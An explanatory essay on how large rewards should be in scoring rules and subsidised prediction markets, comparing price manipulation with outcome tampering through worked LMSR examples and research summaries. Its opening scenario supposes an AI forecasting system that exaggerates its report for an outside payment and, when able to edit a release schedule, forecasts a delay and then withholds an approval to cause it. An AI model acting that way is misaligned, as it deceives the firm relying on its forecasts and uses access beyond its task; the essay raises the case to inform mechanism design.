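# How Large Should the Reward for a Forecast Be? Price Manipulation, Outcome Tampering and AI Forecasters

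## Paying for forecasts: scoring rules, subsidised markets and two ways they fail

Organisations often pay for a probability estimate of an uncertain event. They may pay a single forecaster according to how well the forecast matches what happens, or subsidise a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on the event and the price serves as the forecast. Either way, someone has to choose the stake, meaning the scale of the reward.

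Suppose a firm must decide in January whether to book advertising for a product due on 1 March. It pays an outside supplier whose AI system forecasts the probability that the product will ship on time. A report of 50% earns nothing. A confident report earns more if it proves right, but if it proves wrong, the supplier owes the firm money. The supplier has built the system to earn as much money as possible, and the system's best estimate is 70%.

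At a small stake, the supplier can earn at most about $7 from the forecast. It also sells advertising space, and will make $500 if the firm goes ahead with the campaign, which a report of 90% would ensure. Under a standard payment formula, that exaggeration lowers the expected reward by $1.54, so the system reports 90%.

If the stake is ten thousand times larger, the same exaggeration costs the supplier about $15,400 in expected reward, far more than the $500, so the system has no reason to exaggerate. But if it can also edit the release schedule, it can report a 1% chance of shipping on time and then make that forecast accurate by holding back one approval until 2 March, which makes the product late. It then collects about $68,000, compared with an expected reward of about $8,200 for an honest forecast.

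The small stake allowed price manipulation, which means moving a forecast or a market price away from one's true belief for a benefit outside the market. The large stake encouraged outcome tampering, which means acting to change the event, or the measurement that settles it, to profit from a forecast. A forecaster's outside interest is whatever it gains from the forecast or from decisions based on it, apart from the reward for accuracy. Here the outside interest is the $500.

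### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. The simplest rule, which pays in proportion to the probability reported for the actual outcome, fails because it rewards exaggeration. If the firm paid $1,000 times that probability, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect $580 from reporting 70% and $700 from reporting 100%.

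A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because a forecaster that cannot affect the event maximises its expected reward by reporting its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic score in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general condition for such rules in 1956.

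The logarithmic score is another proper rule, and much of the theory of subsidised markets is based on it. In the shipping example it pays b ln(r/0.5), where r is the probability the report gave to the actual outcome, ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the stake. The table shows the payments for b = $1,000. The last column gives the expected payment for a forecaster whose own probability is 70%.

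| Reported chance of shipping on time | Payment if it ships on time | Payment if it is late | Expected payment at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $182 | −$223 | $61 |
| 70% | $336 | −$511 | $82 |
| 80% | $470 | −$916 | $54 |
| 90% | $588 | −$1,609 | −$71 |
| 99% | $683 | −$3,912 | −$695 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects the highest payment from reporting 70%. Raising the report by one percentage point adds about $14.30 to the payment if the product ships and subtracts about $33.30 if it does not. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss are both about $10, so the change brings no expected benefit. Above 70%, the expected loss from raising the report further exceeds the expected gain, while below 70% the gain is larger and the forecaster should report a higher number. Reporting 100% for an event that does not happen loses an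 infinite amount, so practical schemes have to keep reports away from 0 and 100%.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report is best, so a proper scoring rule stays proper for any positive b. In the shipping example, the rule is proper at both b = $10 and b = $100,000.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, derives honest reporting for an agent who maximises expected money from the score and holds fixed beliefs about the event. The first assumption fails for a supplier with advertising to sell, who also earns money from the report itself. A system that can edit the schedule violates the second, because it can choose the event's probability as well as its report, instead of taking the 70% as given.

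### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A scoring rule pays one forecaster. A sponsor who wants information from many people could open a market, but a market on an obscure question may attract nobody. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain that few people trade in such a market because few others do, and that anyone who posts an order in an empty market reveals information with little chance of being paid for it. They propose a subsidy, which is money that a sponsor is prepared to lose to traders in return for their information.

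Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised a way to spend the subsidy through a scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. They receive the new forecast's score and pay the previous forecaster's score, so they are paid for the change they make. The version that uses a logarithmic score is called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In practice it runs as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at a calculated price.

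Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out the mechanics. The program sells shares in each of n possible outcomes. A share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. The program keeps count of the shares that traders hold, q₁ to qₙ, and computes a cost function from them:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), and receives money if that difference is negative. The price of outcome i is the rate at which the cost function rises as traders buy more of it:

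pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities.

Suppose the firm opens an LMSR market on its launch with b = $1,000 and no shares outstanding. A share in either outcome initially costs 50 cents, and the cost function is at $693.15. A trader who thinks the product has a 70% chance of shipping on time buys shares in that outcome until the price reaches 70 cents. That takes about 847.30 shares and raises the cost function to $1,203.97, so the trader pays the difference of $510.83, or roughly 60 cents a share. If the product ships on time, the shares pay $847.30 and the trader makes a profit of $336.47. If it is late, the trader loses the $510.83.

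These are the payments in the 70% row of the table. In general, a trader who moves the price of the outcome that happens from p to r gains b ln(r/p), which is negative if the trader lowered the price. The liquidity parameter b sets the stake in the market as it does in the score, so doubling b doubles the gain or loss from a given price move. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) extends the equivalence between markets and scoring rules to the wider family of markets built on cost functions, where deepening the market means multiplying the underlying scoring rule by a constant.

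Now a second trader, who puts the probability at 60%, pushes the price from 70 to 60 cents. That trader loses $154.15 if the product ships on time and gains $287.68 if it does not. If it ships on time, the sponsor pays the two traders a net $182.32, which is b ln(0.6/0.5). However many people trade, the sponsor's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the steps in between cancel out.

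This caps the sponsor's cost. A sponsor who opens with equal prices pays at most b ln n, which happens when traders drive the price of the true outcome to 1. With b = $1,000, that is $693 for two outcomes or $2,303 for ten. Hanson shows that sponsors who already have an opinion can lower their expected cost by setting the opening prices to match it. Opening the launch market at 90% cuts the most the sponsor should expect to pay from $693 to $325, but raises the worst case to $2,303, which the sponsor pays if the product is late and traders foresee it.

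The ceiling applies to each market, so a sponsor who runs separate markets on overlapping questions can pay repeatedly for the same information. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, replayed real trades in combination bets on 83 basketball games through independent LMSR markets, one for each combination. The market makers lost $174,050 in total. With the same b, a design that passed information from the simpler bets to the more complex ones made $31.

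Chen and colleagues note that in an LMSR, a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade does best by revealing their belief. For traders who plan ahead, honesty is an equilibrium when their private information is independent given the true outcome. Without that condition, a trader may do better by misleading others first and correcting the price later.

### What a price move is worth

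Before the outcome is known, the first trader expects to gain $336.47 with probability 0.7 and to lose $510.83 with probability 0.3, an average profit of $82.28. Divided by b, that is 0.0823, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trader's belief from the opening price. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a belief r and a price p it is

KL(r‖p) = r₁ ln(r₁/p₁) + … + rₙ ln(rₙ/pₙ)

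The KL divergence between two forecasts is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Under the LMSR, a trader who moves the price from p to a belief r expects to earn b × KL(r‖p). Moshrefi and colleagues show that the sponsor's loss, averaged over outcomes using the closing prices as probabilities, is b times the KL divergence of the closing prices from the opening ones. A dishonest report also lowers the forecaster's expected earnings by b times a KL divergence. In the table, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% gives up b × KL(0.7‖0.9), or $153.66.

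Price moves of the same number of percentage points can earn different expected rewards. At b = $1,000, a trader who moves the price from 50% to their belief of 70% expects to earn $82, while one who moves it from 79% to their belief of 99% expects to earn $193. Direction also affects the reward. Moving the price from 70% to a belief of 50% earns slightly more in expectation than the reverse, because KL(0.5‖0.7) is 0.0872 and KL(0.7‖0.5) is 0.0823.

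The same arithmetic shows how much research a stake will pay for. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, proves that the expected profit from learning a new fact equals b times the information the fact carries about the outcome. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is worth b ln 2.) Suppose the launch market stands at 70% and a visit to the factory would settle the question. The visit is worth $611 to a trader at b = $1,000 and $6.11 at b = $10. If the trip costs $200 in time and travel, nobody makes it at the lower stake, and the forecast stays at 70% even if everyone involved is honest.

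### Order books and what replaces b

The largest prediction markets today use order books instead of the LMSR. In an order book, participants post offers to buy or sell a given number of contracts at a given price, and a trade occurs when somebody accepts. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reports that Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain, switched from an automated market maker to an order book, and that Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, also uses an order book. Aldridge's explanation is that a subsidised market maker is useful when trading partners are scarce, but once enough traders arrive they can quote prices to one another.

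Contracts in an LMSR market, like those on Kalshi and Polymarket, pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The sponsor of an LMSR market takes the other side of every trade, but federal rules bar Kalshi and Polymarket from taking a side, according to Moshrefi and colleagues. On those two platforms, a trader's profit therefore comes from other traders.

The nearest equivalent to b in such a market is depth, the quantity of contracts on offer near the current price. In an LMSR with b = $1,000, raising the price from 50 to 51 cents takes 40 shares. If the same move on an exchange takes 4,000 shares, the order book behaves over that one cent like an LMSR with b = $100,000. The comparison holds only for a moment, because an LMSR's sponsor fixes b, while people who post orders on an exchange can revise or cancel them when news arrives, as *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*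 (2026) points out.

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured depth in a panel of 600 Polymarket markets. Typically, only 14% of the contracts on offer across the ten best price levels were available at the best price, so most of the depth available to a large trader was further from the current price. Markets with more trading had deeper books, but the estimates imply that ten times the volume goes with only about two and a half times the depth. Depth also rose as prices approached 0 or $1, at close to the rate an LMSR with constant b would produce. The match may be a coincidence. Dubach's interpretation is that contracts at these prices tend to be in mature markets heading for a settled answer.

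Depth determines how much money it takes to move a market's price. Open interest, the number of contracts that traders hold at a given time, is closer to a measure of how much money will change hands at settlement, when the market fixes the official outcome and pays holders. A market can have little depth today but large positions left over from last month. Someone could then move its price with little money and also gain a great deal by changing the outcome.

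Exchanges can also cap how much any one person may hold. Kalshi limited each member to $25,000 per contract until it amended the rule in 2023 (*Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits*, 2023). According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), much of the evidence that prediction markets forecast well comes from two earlier venues, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. A position limit reduces what one account can earn from tampering, but it equally restricts a well-informed trader who wants to correct a distorted price.

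### Manipulation, tampering and inside information

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) classifies suspicious trades by what the trader changes: the market price, the event, the process that decides the official result, or only who profits from a piece of information. People often call all of these manipulation.

An example of price manipulation in the launch market would be a project manager who fears cancellation and buys shares at 90 cents, despite privately putting the probability at 70%, so that the board sees a healthy forecast. Nechepurenko's broader category also includes traders who push a price and sell their shares before others correct it, with no purpose beyond the market.

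An engineer who bets on a delay and then withholds a signature commits outcome tampering. So does a colleague who bets on success and persuades whoever settles the market to count three hand-built units as a launch. Nechepurenko treats these as separate problems because the remedies differ, but the motive is the same, and in both cases the profit grows with the stake. The event and its measurement can also be hard to separate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies contracts on the price of an asset over very short periods, where a contract holder can trade the asset just before settlement to move the price that decides the payout.

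Insider trading is neither price manipulation nor outcome tampering. A tester who knows that a component has failed and sells on that knowledge pushes the price towards the truth. This gives the sponsor a better forecast, though the trade may breach a duty to the employer and may be illegal. Nechepurenko adds that an informational advantage does not by itself make a trade unlawful, because that depends on where the information came from and what duties the trader owed.

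However, the person who knows about an outcome can often control it too. In *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, the blogger Lsusr imagines a market on whether Lsusr will publish a post tomorrow. If $500 is enough to change Lsusr's mind, the market works while its liquidity is below $500 and breaks down above that. This is a rule of thumb, since what matters is whether a trader can extract more profit than it costs to change the outcome, not liquidity as such. US regulators have begun to make a similar distinction. *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), by the law firm Cahill, reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed rules in June 2026 that favour sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, over contracts that depend on one person's actions.

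### Why AI forecasters raise the question

The choice of stake matters more with AI forecasters because they can be capable, numerous and able to act. Developers already use scores as rewards in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents built on language models by reinforcement learning, with proper scoring rules as the signal. No money is involved, but the score still has a scale relative to anything else the training rewards, and using a proper rule does not determine what that scale should be. Operators can also run many copies of one system, which should make mispriced forecasts easier to find and correct. However, Aldridge cautions that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors, so their forecasts may not be independent. The ability to act is the largest difference from the classical setting. Weather forecasters cannot change the weather,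 but software agents can now call outside tools and make payments without a person approving each step, through open standards that Aldridge describes. A firm might give one agent the forecast, a trading account and write access to the release schedule. Nechepurenko's recommended controls against tampering include restrictions on people who can influence the event, but an agent with broad access to a company's systems may be able to influence events that nobody thought to cover.

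## Theory of distorted forecasts: why a larger stake makes them costlier

Anyone who distorts a forecast must bet against their own beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, such bets lose money on average, and the loss is proportional to the stake. A sponsor can therefore discourage price manipulation by raising b. How well this works depends on how much the manipulator could gain, and on whether other traders can recognise the distortion and afford to correct it.

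### The cost of moving a price

Suppose the price in the launch market is 50 cents, which matches the true 50% probability that the product ships on time. A project manager who wants the board to see a healthy forecast buys shares until the price reaches 80 cents. With b = $1,000, the manager gains $470 if the product ships on time and loses $916 if it is late, for an expected loss of $223.

In general, a trader who moves the price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the event happens and b ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it does not. When p is the true probability, the expected gain is

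b [p ln(r/p) + (1−p) ln((1−r)/(1−p))] = −b × KL(p‖r)

The trader therefore expects to lose b × KL(p‖r). For the move from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss is 0.223b, or $2.23 at b = $10 and about $22,300 at b = $100,000.

When the market has not yet reached the true probability, a trader who pushes the price past it gives up some profit. A trader who believes the probability is 70% and pushes the price from 50% to 80% still expects to earn $54, but would expect $28 more by stopping at 70%.

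Whoever corrects the price gains what the manipulator loses. A trader who moves the launch market from 80% back to 50% loses $470 if the product ships on time and gains $916 if it is late. These are the manager's payments with the signs reversed, so the trader expects to gain the $223 that the manager expects to lose. A trader who stops at 60% expects to gain $203, which leaves an expected $20 for whoever moves the price the last ten points. If nobody corrects the price, the sponsor keeps the $223 on average but is left with an inaccurate forecast.

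The manager must also buy again after each correction to restore the price to 80%. With three corrections, that means four purchases and a total expected loss of $893. A manipulator who trades last has to buy only once, because nobody trades afterwards to correct the price.

### How far a manipulator pushes

Some outside interests grow steadily with the price. Let v be the manipulator's gain if the price rises by a full unit, from 0 to 1. With v = $200, for example, each percentage point is worth $2. The manipulator chooses r to maximise v × r − b × KL(p‖r). The cost of raising r a little further is b(r−p)/(r(1−r)) per unit of price, and the manipulator stops where this equals v:

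r − p = (v/b) × r(1−r)

For small moves, r(1−r) is close to p(1−p), so the best distortion is about v p(1−p)/b. The table compares this approximation with the exact answer for p = 50% and v = $200.

| b | Price the manipulator chooses | Distortion predicted by the approximation | Expected trading loss | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 97.6% | off the scale | $11.76 | $95.12 |
| $100 | 80.9% | 50 points | $24.06 | $61.80 |
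| $1,000 | 55.0% | 5 points | $4.93 | $9.90 |
| $10,000 | 50.5% | 0.5 points | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Once b is well above v, a tenfold increase in the stake cuts the distortion about tenfold. The distortion never reaches zero, because a small move away from the truth costs almost nothing. For small moves KL(p‖r) is roughly (r−p)²/(2p(1−p)), so the cost grows with the square of the distance. At b = $1,000, moving the price from 50% to 51% costs 20 cents, and moving it to 60% costs $20.41. Raising b can bring the distortion arbitrarily close to zero, but outcome tampering limits how far a sponsor can raise it.

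Other outside interests depend on a single decision. The supplier in the opening example gains $500 if its report reaches 90%, and nothing extra for going higher. If it believes 70%, exaggerating to 90% costs it 0.154b, so any b above about $3,250 deters it completely. But if it believes 89%, exaggerating by one point costs it only 0.00054b, and deterring it would take a stake of about $926,000. A forecaster this close to the threshold will almost always gain by lying, though a one-point error does less harm than a twenty-point one.

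### When manipulators attract informed traders

These calculations assume that the true probability is known. In practice somebody has to discover it, and a manipulator's losses can pay for the research. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, built a model in which this effect can make prices more accurate on average than they would be without a manipulator.

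Hanson and Oprea adapt a market model devised by the economist Albert Kyle. Traders submit orders, and a market maker sees only the total before setting a price, so he cannot tell which orders come from people with information. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the market price's distance from it. The other traders do not know the target, but they know its average and how widely it varies.

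The average target has no effect on prices because traders allow for it. If they expect the project manager to push the launch price up by ten points, they subtract ten points. They cannot allow for the unpredictable part of the target, which leads to some orders being placed for reasons unrelated to the launch. Informed traders profit from taking the other side of those orders. The more the target varies, the larger this profit and the stronger the incentive to become informed.

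Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, analyse a similar market and separate the two parts of the effect. In their model, one trader already knows the answer and another, the stakeholder, profits from the decision that the price will guide. When the market maker has to break even, quadrupling the variance of the stakeholder's interest leads the informed trader to double the size of each order. The informed trader's expected profit also doubles, but the price's accuracy does not change, because the extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra distortion. Accuracy improves only if the higher profit pays for information that nobody would otherwise have gathered.

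Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* applies the result to a market on climate change. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had objected that coal and oil companies would willingly lose money in such a market if the distorted price helped to defeat legislation. Hanson replied that their money would attract better-informed opponents, provided almost anyone could trade. He accepted that a particular purchase can raise the price if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. His claim is about the average over all the interests a manipulator might have and all the information traders might hold, so it does not assure a board that today's price is accurate. Average accuracy can also improve while the damage gets worse, if manipulators distort prices most when the decision matters most.

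The result assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and have unlimited budgets. In practice, a trader needs capital as well as knowledge to correct a price. To move the launch market from 80% back to 50%, a trader must be able to lose $470 at b = $1,000 and about $47,000 at b = $100,000. At the higher stake, a trader with only $1,000 can lower the price from 80% by less than one percentage point.

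Risk-averse traders stop well before their money runs out. Suppose a trader has $1,000, knows that the true probability is 50%, and finds the market at 80%. If the trader maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a common way to model risk aversion, they bring the price down to 53% when b = $100, but only to 66% when b = $1,000 and 77% when b = $10,000. Raising the stake therefore makes a distortion more expensive to create, but also leaves more of it in place when the traders correcting it are few or have little money. A sponsor who raises b needs enough traders, with enough money between them, to share the larger risk.

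*A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading*, by Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei, reaches a similar conclusion about a portfolio manager who pays to gather information. More uninformed trading makes prices more informative when the manager is relatively tolerant of risk, and less informative when the manager is relatively averse to it. Hanson and Oprea's assumption is therefore most plausible when the sums at stake are small compared with the traders' wealth.

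Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, raise two further objections. They find it unsurprising that the average target has no effect, since traders who know it can subtract it. They also point out that Hanson and Oprea did not prove their result for markets based on scoring rules, such as the LMSR.

### When traders cannot tell information from manipulation

In an LMSR, each trader has to interpret the previous trader's price. This is harder when a trader with an outside interest also has information that the others need. Chen, Gao and colleagues study this problem in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, using two traders who each trade once. In their example, a health agency will order flu vaccine according to the closing price of a market on whether flu will be widespread. A vaccine manufacturer trades first and gains from a high closing price.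 The second trader has separate information and no stake in the agency's decision.

In one of their numerical examples, the probability is 64% if the manufacturer's private news is good and 54% if it is bad. A manufacturer with bad news can report 64% anyway, at a cost of 0.021b. If the second trader believes the report, the closing price is ten percentage points too high. Suppose b is $1,000 and the manufacturer gains $10 for each percentage point. The lie then costs $21 and brings in $100, so the second trader has no reason to trust a report of 64%.

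A stake of about $4,760 would make the lie unprofitable, so the manufacturer could report its belief. At lower stakes the closing price can still reflect both traders' information, but the manufacturer has to exaggerate at a loss to be believed. With b = $1,000, a manufacturer with good news can report about 75%. One with bad news would lose at least as much by reporting that figure as it could gain from deceiving the second trader. The second trader therefore infers that the news is good, combines it with their own information and sets the correct closing price. The exaggeration costs the manufacturer an expected $28, which goes to the second trader.

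Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get a qualification to distinguish themselves from less able workers, who would find it too costly. In both cases the signal works only if it costs less for those with something good to reveal. In the flu market, the manufacturer's limit is the highest price it would report to convince the second trader that the news is good. Full revelation is possible exactly when this limit is at least as high with good news as with bad. This always holds when the two traders' information is independent, but it can fail when their information is related, because a manufacturer with bad news may then expect to gain more from being believed than one with good news.

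Even when full revelation is possible, it may not happen. In other equilibria, a manufacturer with bad news sometimes makes the report that goes with good news, so the second trader discounts that report. In the most extreme case, the manufacturer makes the same report whatever it knows. Chen and colleagues argue that the revealing equilibria are more natural, partly because they give the two traders the largest combined payoff when the outside gain rises faster and faster as the price increases. They acknowledge that it is hard to predict which equilibrium real traders would reach.

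The argument depends on the second trader knowing for certain that the manufacturer has an outside interest. Suppose the trader knows only that there is some chance of one. A manufacturer without an outside interest has no reason to exaggerate, so it reports 64% when the news is good. A manufacturer with an interest can imitate it by reporting 64% when the news is bad. Chen and colleagues prove that if this imitation is profitable, prices cannot reveal everything, however small the chance of an outside interest. In the example, a stake above $4,760 would make imitation unprofitable and restore honest reporting. A large stake is therefore most useful when traders cannot identify the manipulator.

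In Hanson and Oprea's model, uncertainty about a manipulator improves accuracy because the other traders can research the question themselves, and a manipulator gives them more reason to do so. The same uncertainty reduces accuracy in the flu market because the second trader cannot investigate further and has to rely on what the manufacturer reveals.

Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who does not care about losing money. Their example is a market on how many citations a scientific paper will receive. An assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision might pay more than $1 for a contract on their own paper, even though the contract can never pay out more than $1. The expected cost of a distortion does not deter such a trader, but their budget still limits how far they can move the price. Someone prepared to lose at most $1,000 can push an LMSR price from 50% to 82% at b = $1,000, but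 only to 55% at b = $10,000.

The more serious threat is that other traders will mistake the manipulator's trade for information. In Huang and Shoham's model the manipulator has no information and trades before an honest trader:

- If the honest trader knows about the manipulator, they ignore the manipulator's trade and set the price from their own information.
- If the honest trader does not suspect a manipulator, the manipulator imitates someone with the most favourable information possible, and the honest trader believes it.
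- If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator picks at random among the most favourable reports that an informed trader might make. Always claiming the very best news could give the manipulator away, especially if such news is rare.

Huang and Shoham propose a remedy for the unsuspecting trader that does not depend on the stake. They limit how far anyone can move the price in one turn and let traders take repeated turns. A trader who uses less than the full allowance has reached the price they believe in, which reveals what they know. A manipulator imitating extreme information keeps using the full allowance for longer. The market therefore closes once all but one trader have revealed their information, on the assumption that the one left is the manipulator.

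They simulated markets with two to four traders and limits of between 1 and 50 percentage points per turn. On average, stopping early gave a more accurate price than letting trading finish, whatever the limit. In the best cases it removed about 90% of the error. In most cases with two traders and small limits, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method worked poorly when honest traders also tended to hold very favourable information. The simulated traders considered only their current turn, and the manipulator did not adapt to the stopping rule. A manipulator who knew the rule might do better by claiming slightly less extreme information and finishing sooner.

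### How much a decision maker should spend

A sponsor who wants to make manipulation expensive has to pay for a deeper market. Tetlock and Hahn ask how much depth is worth buying. In their example, a farmer must decide how much effort to put into planting before knowing the year's rainfall, which weather experts can research at a cost. In the model, the farmer's expected profit from planting rises in step with how much the market price reduces the variance, or average squared error, of the rainfall forecast.

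The farmer opens a market and sets prices that respond too little to the experts' orders. An expert who expects heavy rain can then buy contracts for less than they are worth, and this profit pays for the research. The farmer loses money on the trades and earns it back through better planting. Because the price moves too little, the farmer responds to a rise by increasing planting more than the price alone would suggest. The best subsidy is the one at which another dollar of expected trading losses would add only a dollar of planting profit.

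This subsidy is larger when rainfall is more uncertain, because information is then worth more. It is smaller than would be best for the farmer and the experts together. Experts hold back some of their trades to avoid moving the price against themselves, so the farmer has to pay them more than their research costs. Even with very many experts, the farmer's subsidy induces only about 79% of the socially best amount of research.

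Tetlock and Hahn then add the stakeholder, such as a customer, competitor or employee of the farmer. The stakeholder is as likely to want more planting as less, and only the stakeholder knows which. There is now a single expert, who knows the rainfall exactly and at no cost. In this version, the farmer should subsidise the market only if the variance of the stakeholder's interest is smaller than the variance of the rainfall.

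Suppose it is a quarter as large. Without a subsidy, the price removes half of the farmer's uncertainty, measured by variance. By Tetlock and Hahn's equations, the farmer's best subsidy makes the market almost twice as deep. The expert then trades about 93% more and the stakeholder about 35% more, so a larger share of the orders reflects information, and the price removes 67% of the uncertainty. If removing all of it would be worth $100,000, the farmer loses about $12,000 on trades and gains about $17,000 from better planting, ending up roughly $5,000 ahead.

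In the model, the farmer should stop subsidising the market altogether once the stakeholder's interest varies as much as the rainfall does. The stakeholder's losses then already reward the expert for trading, and further depth would cost more than it was worth. This depends on the expert having perfect information and enough money to oppose the stakeholder. A sponsor whose market has no such trader cannot rely on a manipulator's losses to replace the subsidy.

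### Paying an expert to give up a preferred decision

A sponsor who deals with a single forecaster and knows its outside interest can remove the incentive to lie at any stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) calls the payment formula a compensation rule. The sponsor pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision the sponsor takes. The forecaster's total income, including the outside gain, then equals the score, so honest reporting is best. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

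In the opening example, the firm can subtract the supplier's $500 advertising gain from its payment to the supplier whenever it books the campaign. Reporting 90% instead of 70% would then bring the supplier no outside benefit and would still reduce its expected score. The firm does not need to reveal in advance which forecasts would lead it to book, provided the supplier can check the decision afterwards.

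The supplier may refuse to take part, however. If it expects the firm to book the campaign anyway, it would rather keep the $500 and make no forecast. To secure its cooperation, the firm has to guarantee that forecasting never leaves the supplier worse off than getting its preferred decision without a forecast. In effect, the firm pays $500 whenever it decides against the campaign. Boutilier concludes that such payments make sense when the expert's interest is small compared with the sponsor's, or when the two mostly want the same decisions. An employer that can require its staff to forecast may not need to make these payments.

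A sponsor rarely knows the expert's interest exactly. Boutilier supposes that the sponsor knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a range of width δ. If the sponsor subtracts an estimate of the gain chosen from within that range, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the sponsor always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. The score then has to penalise misreports heavily enough to outweigh this remaining gain.

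Suppose the campaign would earn the firm $10,000 if the product ships on time and cost it $90,000 if the product is late, so the firm should book only if on-time shipping is at least 90% likely. The firm knows that the supplier would gain between $400 and $600 from the booking, and subtracts $500. A supplier that gains $600 can therefore still make $100 by lying. The table shows the beliefs at which this supplier would overstate the probability as 90%, and the most that the firm can expect to lose as a result.

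| Stake and deduction | Beliefs that the supplier exaggerates to 90% | Largest expected loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| b = $10,000, no deduction | 78.2% to 90% | $11,800 |
| b = $10,000, $500 deducted | 85.5% to 90% | $4,500 |
| b = $1,000,000, $500 deducted | 89.6% to 90% | $420 |

Raising the stake a hundredfold shrinks the range of dishonest reports only about tenfold, because the cost of a small lie grows with the square of its size. Learning more about the supplier's interest has the same effect as raising the stake. If the firm could narrow the remaining $100 to $1, it would get the protection of the $1,000,000 stake while paying the supplier at b = $10,000. Overestimating the interest is also a problem, because a supplier that gains only $400 from the campaign but has $500 deducted has a reason to talk the firm out of it.

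A misreport harms the sponsor only if it changes the decision. The score therefore needs to be steep only near the probabilities at which the sponsor would switch decisions, and steepest where the wrong decision would do the most damage. The firm could penalise errors heavily around 90% and much more lightly around 30%, where a small exaggeration would not change its decision. It cannot do this with the logarithmic score, because a single parameter, b, sets the penalties at every probability. Keeping the threshold secret also helps, according to Boutilier, but a supplier who can make a reasonable guess at it may still lie.

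Compensation rules are harder to use in a market. One trader's report may support a decision that the next trader reverses by moving the price. The first trader might then gain more by seeking the largest compensation payment than by reporting honestly. Boutilier considers this problem difficult to solve. In an anonymous market, the sponsor also cannot tell whose outside interests to subtract.

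## Theory of outcome tampering: why a larger stake makes it more profitable

A price manipulator expects to lose money by betting against the true probability, but someone who can change the event can profit by betting on an unlikely outcome and then making it likely. Under the LMSR, the expected profit is proportional to b, while the expense or effort of tampering, such as paying a bribe or withholding a signature, usually doesn't depend on the market. A larger stake therefore makes more kinds of tampering worthwhile.

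### The profit from changing an event

Suppose the launch market correctly puts the chance of shipping on time at 10%. A manager could raise the chance to 90% by secretly hiring contractors for $5,000. The manager buys shares until the price reaches 90%, then hires the contractors. If the product ships on time, the manager earns b ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197b, on the shares. If it ships late, the manager loses the same amount. The chance of shipping on time is now 90%, so the expected profit from the shares is 0.8 × 2.197b, or 1.758b.

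In general, a trader who raises the probability from the market price p to s, and buys until the price is also s, expects the same trading profit as an honest trader who believes s. If the act costs c, the net gain is

b × KL(s‖p) − c

Tampering is profitable when b exceeds c/KL(s‖p). The manager's trading profit is $17.58 at b = $10 and $1,758 at b = $1,000, both less than the $5,000 cost of the contractors. The trading profit exceeds that cost once b is above about $2,840, and at b = $100,000 it is about $176,000.

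The firm might welcome the manager's intervention, but traders can also profit from sabotage, often by more. If the price is 90%, a trader who guarantees an on-time launch earns b ln(1/0.9), or 0.105b, while one who guarantees a delay earns b ln(1/0.1), or 2.303b. Causing a delay may also be easier, since one person can hold up a launch that needs many people to succeed.

A small influence on the outcome earns very little. At b = $1,000, someone who raises a probability from 50% to 51% and trades on the change expects to earn 20 cents. Raising it to 60% earns $20, and raising it to certainty earns $693. The incentive is stronger for a trader who already holds a position. A trader who honestly moved the launch price from 50% to 70% holds about 847 shares, so each further percentage point of probability adds $8.47 to their expected payout. Honest trading can therefore give someone a reason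 to interfere with the event later.

The cap on the sponsor's loss does not limit a tamperer's profit, because other traders pay part of it. Suppose honest traders raise the launch price from 50% to 90% at b = $1,000, and a saboteur then bets on a delay and causes it. The saboteur makes $2,303, of which $693 comes from the sponsor and $1,609 from the honest traders (figures are rounded).
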